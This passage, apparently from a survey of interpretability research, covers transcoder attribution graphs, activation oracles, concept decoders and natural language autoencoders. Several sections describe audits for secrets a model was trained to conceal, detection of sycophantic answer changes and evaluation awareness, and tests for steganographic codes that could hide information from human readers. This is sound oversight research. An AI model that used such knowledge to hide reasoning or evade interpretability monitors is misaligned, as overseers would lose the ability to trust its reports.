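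Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight about 25% of the time, and all their published examples come from these successes. The failures have several causes. In the graph for a scrambled request for malware, almost every node was an error term, so the graph did not show why the model refused. Transcoders are likely to do worst on prompts like this one, which look unlike ordinary text. Graphs also omit inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on those features being suppressed.

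Attention causes a different kind of gap, because the local replacement model copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

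Barez and colleagues still cite the 50% figure in their 2026 survey, but newer results range widely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters produced the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. This doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved, because agreement depends heavily on whether the test includes easy tokens and is automatically 100% if the replacement model includes error terms.

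For *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers replaced all 32 feed-forward blocks of the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders, without adding error terms. The pictures kept their composition, object placement and general style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds a similar limit in an image classifier. Performance stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

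### Same outputs, different workings

These figures measure how closely the copy's numbers match the original's. Even a perfect match would not show whether the two models compute the answer in the same way. Šekrst and Geld object that two mechanisms with the same output in every test score as equally faithful, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

A copy can match a network's outputs but compute them differently, just as many different programs can sort a list with the same result (Olah 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). Olah found that a transcoder can do this even within a single layer. Requiring the transcoder to match the original after every layer, and not only at the end, may still be a partial safeguard, because two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same program.

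His example is a small network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using the rule

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned this rule. Olah then made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. Under the rule, this list activates three features. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that one list, because the sparsity penalty, which is meant to make the copy readable, is lower for one active feature than for three. The original network has no such part and processes the list like any other, so the transcoder had memorized something that the original had not.

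In this example, adding a Jacobian matching term to the loss largely solved the problem. The term penalizes differences in how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in the input. Olah presents the result as preliminary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also lists Jacobian matching as a proposed remedy and warns that an explanation with the wrong mechanism may fail on unfamiliar data.

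Cross-layer transcoders have a related weakness, because the loss penalizes one feature that writes to many layers less than separate features that each write to one. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The combined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so in the formula above its penalty is λ tanh(2ca). Four separate features of the same strength would have a total penalty of 4λ tanh(ca), which is always more than twice as much. This difference helps when the later layers only repeat what an early one computed. But when they compute something new from it, the transcoder can reduce its penalty by predicting their results directly from the early layer, which leaves out the intermediate step.

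The 2026 conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* applies a cross-layer transcoder to a small network whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder reproduced the network's behavior but turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer transcoders and separate transcoders for each layer sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behavior.

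On the Dallas prompt, this bias would remove "Texas" and leave only an arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin". The "Texas" step is more credible because it appeared in Haiku's graph despite this bias. The direct arrows are more doubtful because they could reflect a real shortcut in Haiku or one the transcoder introduced.

### Checking the copy against the original

The best reply to the objection is that "Sacramento" came from Haiku, not from the copy. Lindsey and colleagues took the features from the transcoder, but they inserted the changes into Haiku's computation and recorded Haiku's answer. If the transcoder had invented the "Texas" step, swapping it for "California" would probably not have produced the right capital. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects.

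Some successful interventions are weaker evidence. The researchers apply a change over a range of layers, hold the feed-forward outputs there at their altered values, and keep attention fixed. Within that range, a feature's direct effect on the next one must agree with the graph, because they calculate both from the same weights. Only effects after that range, especially on the model's final answer, can contradict the graph.

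The researchers also have some freedom in how they intervene. They usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the answer, so they push them well below zero. The results tend to match the graph in direction more than in detail. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, separate groups of features handle the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

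Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes to both the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer, and the replacement model's errors were worse for the size of the effects than for their direction.

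Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that interventions leave the problem "reduced and not removed", because the features researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder. That seems right for the Dallas prompt. The swap is strong evidence that Haiku holds information about the state at an intermediate stage and uses it to choose the capital. It doesn't show that Haiku has a distinct "Texas" component like the one in the diagram, or how much of the answer depends on it.

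Lindsey and colleagues estimate that an experienced reader needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and the interventions can take longer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has since moved away from its main long-term goal of breaking models down completely into readable components, toward work it expects to help with safety sooner.

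## How is a network trained to answer questions about another network's activations?

Asking a language model to describe an activation's contents in English would be much quicker than working through an attribution graph. An ordinary model can do this to some extent without being trained for it, and fine-tuning makes it much better.

### Reading an activation without training

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to interpret its own activations. The method runs the model on one prompt and copies the activation at a chosen layer and position. It then runs the model on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", replaces the activation at X with the copied one, and lets the model continue. The continuation should be about whatever the copied activation represents.

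One experiment applied this method to the last token of "Alexander the Great", copying the activation from one layer after another. Copies from the earliest layers produced text about Great Britain, later ones produced text about the Great Depression, and only copies from still later layers produced text about Alexander. The model apparently needs several layers to identify the person the name refers to. Across twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the method clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

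A correct answer doesn't prove that the activation contained that answer. If the copied activation represents France and the new prompt is "The capital of X is", the later layers might supply "Paris" themselves. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those layers. They can rule out leakage from the rest of the original prompt, because none of it reaches the new one.

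*SelfIE* (2024) also relies on a model's ability to put its activations into words. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) argue that both methods are often brittle, because an activation from the middle of a model differs from the model's normal input. Barez and colleagues present fine-tuning as the remedy, since it can teach a model to read the unfamiliar input.

### Planting an answer in the target model

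Each fine-tuning example needs an activation, a question and the right answer. Nobody knows what an arbitrary activation means, so Pan and colleagues first give the target model known content. They put a hidden instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", before an ordinary question, such as "What color is the sky?", and the model replies like a pirate. Another language model, which sees the instruction, then writes questions and answers about it, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate".

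The explainer, which they call a decoder, starts as a copy of the target model. It receives activations from the target model's layer 15, inserted at its own first layer, followed by the question. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to minimize

loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the t-th token of the right answer. The loss is low when the decoder gives every token of that answer a high probability.

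If the decoder always received the activations over the word "pirate", it could learn only to read off that word. For part of the training data, the researchers therefore withhold the activations over the instruction and supply only those over the question about the sky. These still contain some information about the instruction, because attention passes information from earlier words to later ones. The full dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about facts given in the prompt.

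In one test, the target model played one of 25 scientists, none of whom had appeared in training. The decoder received only activations from the user's side of the conversation. It still identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which received the whole conversation, and 77.3 points more often than SelfIE. The method works much better with larger models, identifying 12% of the scientists with 1 billion parameters and 92% with 8 billion.

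In another test, the decoder received the activation for a subject, such as a country, and answered a question about it, such as what its currency is. Its accuracy averaged about 70% across six kinds of question, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes. The comparison with probes is partly unfair because, if the activation encodes only "Italy", the decoder can supply "euro" from its own knowledge, while a linear probe cannot. Patchscopes has the same advantage, so the decoder's gain over Patchscopes is better evidence that training helps.

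The training answers describe the hidden instruction, but nobody has checked that the activations contain the information in those answers. When they don't, the decoder learns to guess. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may hallucinate because no ground truth exists for activations.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the same kind of explainer on a much larger and more varied dataset, hoping it would answer almost any question. They made oracles for three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

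In the open models, the oracle's prompt names the layer that the activations come from, then has one question mark for each activation as a placeholder, then the question. For three activations it might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

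The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v is scaled down to length 10 before it is added to h, so activations from different layers all have a similar length when they are added. Pan and colleagues replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at this layer, the activations grew about 100,000 times longer during training.

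The million training examples, about 65 million tokens in all, come from three tasks:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the words just before or just after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example on whether a film review is negative |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions from Pan and colleagues' dataset |

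Context prediction is self-supervised, meaning the text itself provides the right answer, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from web pages and chat logs. The words to predict never overlap with the words that the activations come from, so the oracle can't succeed just by identifying the current word. Training takes little compute by the field's standards, about 10 hours on one high-end chip for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Confidence and Calibration* (2026) took about 36 hours on one chip to apply the recipe to a newer 27-billion-parameter model.

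Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the variety of the training data matters by adding one kind of data after another, across twelve combinations of model and task. Ten of the twelve did best with the full mixture. Each addition also increased the amount of data, so they ran another comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model with 400,000 examples in each condition. The mixture with context prediction did better on most measures than the one without it, although it contained fewer question-and-answer examples. Training on the full million examples gave better results than either.

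### Finding what a model was trained to hide

The main tests were audits, in which an oracle had to discover something that other researchers had trained a model to conceal. One audit used the game Taboo, in which a player hints at a word without saying it. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B had each learned to play with one secret word, such as "moon". The researchers asked the model for its word. After it gave a harmless reply, they passed its activations to the oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

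The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, which had not been taught the game, and the secret word never appeared in the prompt. Under those conditions, 21% accuracy is impressive generalization, but an auditor would still have received a wrong word about four times in five. Accuracy was higher when the oracle received only the activation at the start of the assistant's reply, but an auditor who doesn't already know the secret would find it hard to discover which position works best.

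In a second audit, a 70-billion-parameter model followed an instruction encoded as what looks like random characters. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Anthropic, which had researchers on the project, notes that this was the only audit in which oracles did not match or beat every other method, because clever prompting could get the model to reveal its secret.

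For another audit, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on a prompt asking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference in activations. An AI agent then used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier specialized method. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training. Most of these models behaved so normally on other subjects that a higher score was unrealistic.

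The oracles were worse at recovering facts about 100 invented people that the researchers had trained into a model. Given only the prompt "My name is Maria Silva", the open-model oracles named attributes such as her favorite food about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and the Claude oracle did so 35% of the time. The open models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. The models may account for part of the gap, because their own accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions.

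In all these audits, the researchers had changed the model in one narrow way. Ordinary training changes many things at once, and Karvonen and colleagues say oracles still need testing on more realistic models. They also report that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

Anthropic lists further drawbacks. An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, whereas a sparse autoencoder can bring up features nobody was looking for. An oracle may also infer something the target model did not. For example, the target model might represent several clues that a user is Irish without combining them, and a powerful oracle could infer the user's nationality from those clues. Each answer also takes more computation than producing the activation did.

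### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An oracle gives no reasons, so a reader has no direct way to see what an answer rests on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by limiting what the explainer receives. An encoder turns each activation a into scores for 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

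W_enc and b compute the scores, and W_emb turns the remaining scores back into a vector for the decoder. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives this vector and the question but not the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model processes 32 tokens, the encoder converts the activations from the last 16 into concepts, and the decoder uses the concepts to predict the next 16 tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as the user's job. They also label every concept with a version of the explain-and-simulate procedure that OpenAI used for neurons. A reader who doubts an answer can look up which concepts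 were active.

The researchers tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gives the wrong answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When they asked the decoder which concepts other than numbers the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in more than 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is consistent with both results.

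The other example is weaker. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. Asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, a highly active concept had a label that included legal contexts. But the same label also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many prompts unrelated to law. The encoder keeps 16 concepts for every token, so a longer prompt has many chances to produce a match. Even a well-labeled concept shows only that the information was available to the decoder, not that the model refused because of it.

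The limit on concepts sometimes lowers the decoder's accuracy. Once the decoder had trained on enough text, it answered questions about users roughly as well as a LatentQA decoder that read the full activations. It was also tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. On one type, which hid the request in a dream, the concept decoder recognized the harmful content in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another type, removing the limit more than tripled its success, evidently because the 16 concepts had left out much of the information it needed.

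### Vague answers and nearby keywords

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested publicly released oracles on tasks unlike those in their training. It reports that many answers were too vague to be wrong and that the oracles confidently made up details when pressed for specifics.

The paper attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from them. The training encourages this, because 600,000 of the million examples reward predicting nearby text. Suppose a model writes "let me check the last digit" and then changes its mind. If an oracle answers that the model is unsure about the last digit, it may have recovered only that phrase, which a person could have read in the transcript.

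To exclude this, the researchers designed three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't contain the answer:

- The target model receives an arithmetic problem, and the oracle has to predict the result before the model writes any of it.
- The target model changes its answer to please the user and justifies the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle has to tell these cases from honest ones.
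- The target model works on a puzzle that lacks a key piece of information, and the oracle has to identify what the model is confused about.

The oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks. On the arithmetic task, they gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. They did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, they found that the oracles' correct answers mostly restated keywords near the activations. Another problem the paper describes is that an oracle can answer from its own knowledge without using the activations.

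The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They could choose between several plausible reasons for a change of mind, and they detected a slight artificial shift in a model's activations before it showed in the model's text. The paper calls the results a "meaningful negative update" on released oracles as general safety tools but describes the problems as fixable.

Some of the poor results come from the way researchers ask and score the questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles built on Alibaba's Qwen models often answer "No" to a yes-or-no question whatever the evidence. On a task of detecting flattery of the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, which is chance. The researchers then ignored the answer and compared how strongly the oracle favored "Yes" over "No" in each case. By this measure, a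 flattering response ranked above an honest one 83% of the time. Rewording the question also changed the rankings much less than it changed the accuracy.

So the oracle had read something relevant from the activations, even though its stated answers were useless. But a user needs a cutoff to turn such a ranking into a verdict, and choosing one usually requires some cases with known answers. The correction also doesn't help with open questions such as the arithmetic task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the two results, because an oracle may favor whichever option comes last.

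### A revised recipe and AObench

Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce the vagueness and hallucination that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda described in March 2026. They blamed part of the problem on the LatentQA dataset, whose questions ask about details of a complicated prompt. The activations may not contain those details, so training on such questions could teach an oracle to guess or stay vague.

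To build the replacement dataset, a language model splits the target model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) into two parts. It then writes a question about the second part, such as which approach the target model is about to try. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. The answer comes from what the target model went on to write, so it concerns the model's own reasoning instead of an instruction from someone else.

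They also drew the context-prediction examples from text the target model had written, supplied activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the activations enter the oracle. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests that includes the Taboo game, mental arithmetic and predicting a change of mind. One test addresses text inversion by giving the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checking whether its answers differ as they should.

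On a scale where 0 is chance, the average AObench score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single gain. The score for specific answers more than doubled, from 0.076 to 0.205, but was still low. Hallucinations became more common at first, because more specific answers contain more claims that can be wrong. Over the later changes, the score for avoiding them rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

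Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. The improvement may be smaller on other material, because they designed both the training recipe and the benchmark, and several of the tests concern chains of thought, as the new training questions do. They also used language models to grade open answers and found the grades noisy. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

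Users can reduce an oracle's errors without retraining it, either by giving it more activations or by asking the same question several times. When asked why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed more than about 20 activations to outperform an ordinary model that read the full text. On the Taboo game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Asking ten times and keeping only the cases where at least eight answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold.

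*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a later oracle that receives activations from every layer of the target model, each inserted at the matching layer of the oracle. Bauer and colleagues also suggest training oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models, to make the oracles better at spotting what fine-tuning changed. Such training may also create blind spots for particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes in oracles trained on models that play Taboo.

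All these training methods take their answers from a source other than the activation, such as a planted instruction, the surrounding text or the model's later reasoning. Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders to be a better starting point for training oracles, because the autoencoders' training signal comes from the activation itself.

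## How can an explainer be trained when nobody knows the right explanation?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains mainly by turning an activation into English and back. One model, the verbalizer, describes the activation, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild it from that text alone. Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Similarly, someone who can't read Korean can check a Korean translation by having a second translator turn it back into English.

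Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and released others for open models. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design, called Consistency Lens, in 2023.

### One round of training

Each round of training has five steps:

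1. Run the target model on a text, record the activation h at one token and one layer, and rescale it to length 1. For the main Claude NLAs, the layer is two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give h to the verbalizer and sample a description z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which returns a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with low errors more likely.

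Both models therefore work to minimize the same quantity, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt asks for an explanation of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the numbers that normally represent this token with h multiplied by a large constant. They suspect that this scaling helps the activation pass through the early layers mostly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

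The reconstructor has the same architecture but stops at the layer that h came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned conversion turns its own activation r at the last token into the result:

ĥ = Ar + b

Training sets the matrix A and the vector b. Šekrst and Geld explain that the conversion is necessary because the state of a model that has just read a description, r, lies in a different region of the activation space from the state of a model in the middle of the original text, h.

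Updating the reconstructor is ordinary regression, because the right output for each description is the activation it came from. The verbalizer has no right output to copy. Its weights affect the error only through the words it happens to sample, so the researchers use reinforcement learning with the negative error as the reward:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and training compares their errors, so nobody has to decide what the activation means. Suppose it writes four descriptions of the activation at the end of "The capital of France is", with errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.34. The average is 0.27, so training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely.

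### The reconstruction score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA has an error of 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

When h and ĥ both have length 1, the error depends only on the angle between them:

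‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

An error of 0.24 therefore means a cosine similarity of 0.88. The FVE also depends on how much the activations vary. If guessing the average gave an error of only 0.4, the same reconstructions would have an FVE of 0.4 instead of 0.7. An FVE of 0.7 also doesn't show whether the missing 30% matters to an auditor.

### Why training starts with summaries by Claude

A plain copy of the target model produces nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, which is ordinary fine-tuning on example descriptions. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce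 the activation from the description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never give Claude the activation. They ask it for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words. For a text about Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's description says in part that the next words must complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine a model's internal processing, and that it introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, in which Claude might have speculated about an AI assistant's thoughts.

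Without further precautions, reinforcement learning could destroy this readable style, because the loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

The text could also be readable but false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "winter" whenever it should write "summer", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The reconstructions would be unchanged, but the explanations would mislead human readers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect such a swap, however many words it involves.

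To preserve the style, the researchers subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's reward. For each position in the description, the penalty is

β Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p₀(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to token t and p₀(t) is the probability it gave right after the warm start. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the verbalizer drifts away from its starting style. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 0.01 when they trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

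The penalty makes explanations more likely to keep sounding like Claude's summaries, but it doesn't make them true. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from implausible explanations reached nearly the same FVE as a standard one.

### What improves during training, and what gets worse

After the warm start, the Claude NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

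NLAs for open models have reached similar scores. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, the developer ceselder reports a rise from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps. One of the NLAs released with the original paper, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, has an FVE of 0.752 on the training data, according to its model card.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks with known answers to test whether the explanations also became more informative. In one, the target model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square either always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanation should show which.

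Scores on the five tasks rose during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification task. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. FVE is therefore better for tracking one NLA's training than for comparing NLAs built for different models.

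Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that an ordinary language model would do well on all five tasks if it could read the original text. So the gains are evidence that the explanations came to contain more information, but not that they contained anything that wasn't in the text.

More training doesn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, and every score they tracked rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing the secret word of models trained to play Taboo. But they got worse at identifying the period a book was written in, and at naming a technique the model might have used to solve a math problem without writing out any steps. The reconstruction reward rose throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations may lose details useful to an auditor as they gain details more useful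 for reconstruction.

The verbalizer could get a good reconstruction by copying the original text instead of explaining anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations sometimes quoted whole sentences, though quotations did not dominate. An explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, so the verbalizer can't copy everything.

The explainer may not need to copy much of the text, however. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. On average, that NLA's explanations shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A respectable FVE can therefore come largely from words the reader already has.

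Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured a steady decline in writing quality, which they find unsurprising because they didn't reward good writing. Part of the decline may come from a logarithmic transformation they applied to the reward. In informal experiments without it, training was slower but the text was substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that writing defects and unsupported details increased during training. They trace both problems to using a single activation as the target. Suppose one description fits two activations, and another description fits a different pair with the same midpoint and the same distance between them. In both cases the reconstructor's best guess is the midpoint, with the same error. The two descriptions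 therefore earn the same reward, although a reader would learn different things from them.

Lek and colleagues' alternative accounts for the whole range of activations that a description allows. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported details and writing defects.

Bazzani and Mossing changed the verbalizer's input instead. A standard verbalizer receives one layer and can miss information that is easier to read at another. For six of the Taboo models, their standard NLA revealed the secret word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They then trained a verbalizer on 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This verbalizer was better at picking up information from early layers and did about as well or better on the other tests. Making the reconstructor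 rebuild several layers had no clear benefit.

### Tests for hidden codes

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that a human reader would overlook. For instance, the order of the paragraphs or the choice between two synonyms might encode information. Hiding information in ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explainer and reconstructor relied on exact wording or order by rewriting explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its bullet points or translated it into French. Such reliance should have made the FVE fall sharply, but it fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

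Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims and the other compressed the explanation into two or three sentences. The researchers reasonably attribute these drops to missing content, so we can't tell from these two rewrites whether there was also a code.

The paraphrase and translation tests are good evidence against codes based on wording, but they can't detect a code based on meaning. If the verbalizer always wrote "winter" in place of "summer", the French translation would contain "hiver" (winter), and the reconstructor might decode that as summer just as well.

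Denamganaï looked for private conventions in another way, using the NLAs released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A reconstructor turned an explanation and several short accounts of a conversation, only one of which was true, into vectors. It then ranked the accounts by how close they were to the explanation. Denamganaï compared the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to the reconstructor from the other NLA, which had no chance to learn a private code with that verbalizer.

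On Qwen's explanations, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the partner. On Gemma's explanations, the partner did better when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that this pair had developed some conventions of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no sign of a code in their runs, but they think that enough training would probably produce one.

### Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracles

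In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), Chalnev independently developed almost the same method, with a verbalizer and a reconstructor for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer is designed like an activation oracle, and its warm start used about 50,000 examples of the kind that oracles train on, not summaries by Claude. It then trained with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps, writing four descriptions of each activation. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction.

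The similarity reached about 0.8, which corresponds to an error of 0.4 by the formula above. This is different from an FVE of 0.8. For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.8, the FVE would be 0.5.

Chalnev is more pessimistic about the results than Anthropic. The descriptions often had the right topic and structure but the wrong details. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about a girl named Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev turned descriptions back into activations, the original was the closest match among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev thinks this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

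Another test compared the descriptions with linear probes. A probe classified the activation at the last token of a text directly, while a language model answered the same question from the description:

| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it positive or negative? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is it about a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
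| Which of two languages is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The failure on languages came partly from training only on English text, and adding other languages raised the score from 50.7% to 78.5%. Arithmetic is a clearer case of lost information. For multiplications with two-digit answers, no description gave the right result, and only 52% contained the correct first digit. A probe on the same activations found the first digit every time.

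A researcher who already knows what to look for is therefore better off with a probe. Chalnev also stresses that training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and that guessing the original text is an easy way to do this. The warning applies to Anthropic's NLAs too, because their reconstructors are built from the target model as well.

### Turning a verbalizer into an oracle

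An NLA gives a general description, and the reader can't ask it a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by fine-tuning the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on Pan and colleagues' question-and-answer dataset. They fine-tuned versions from four stages of the NLA's training.

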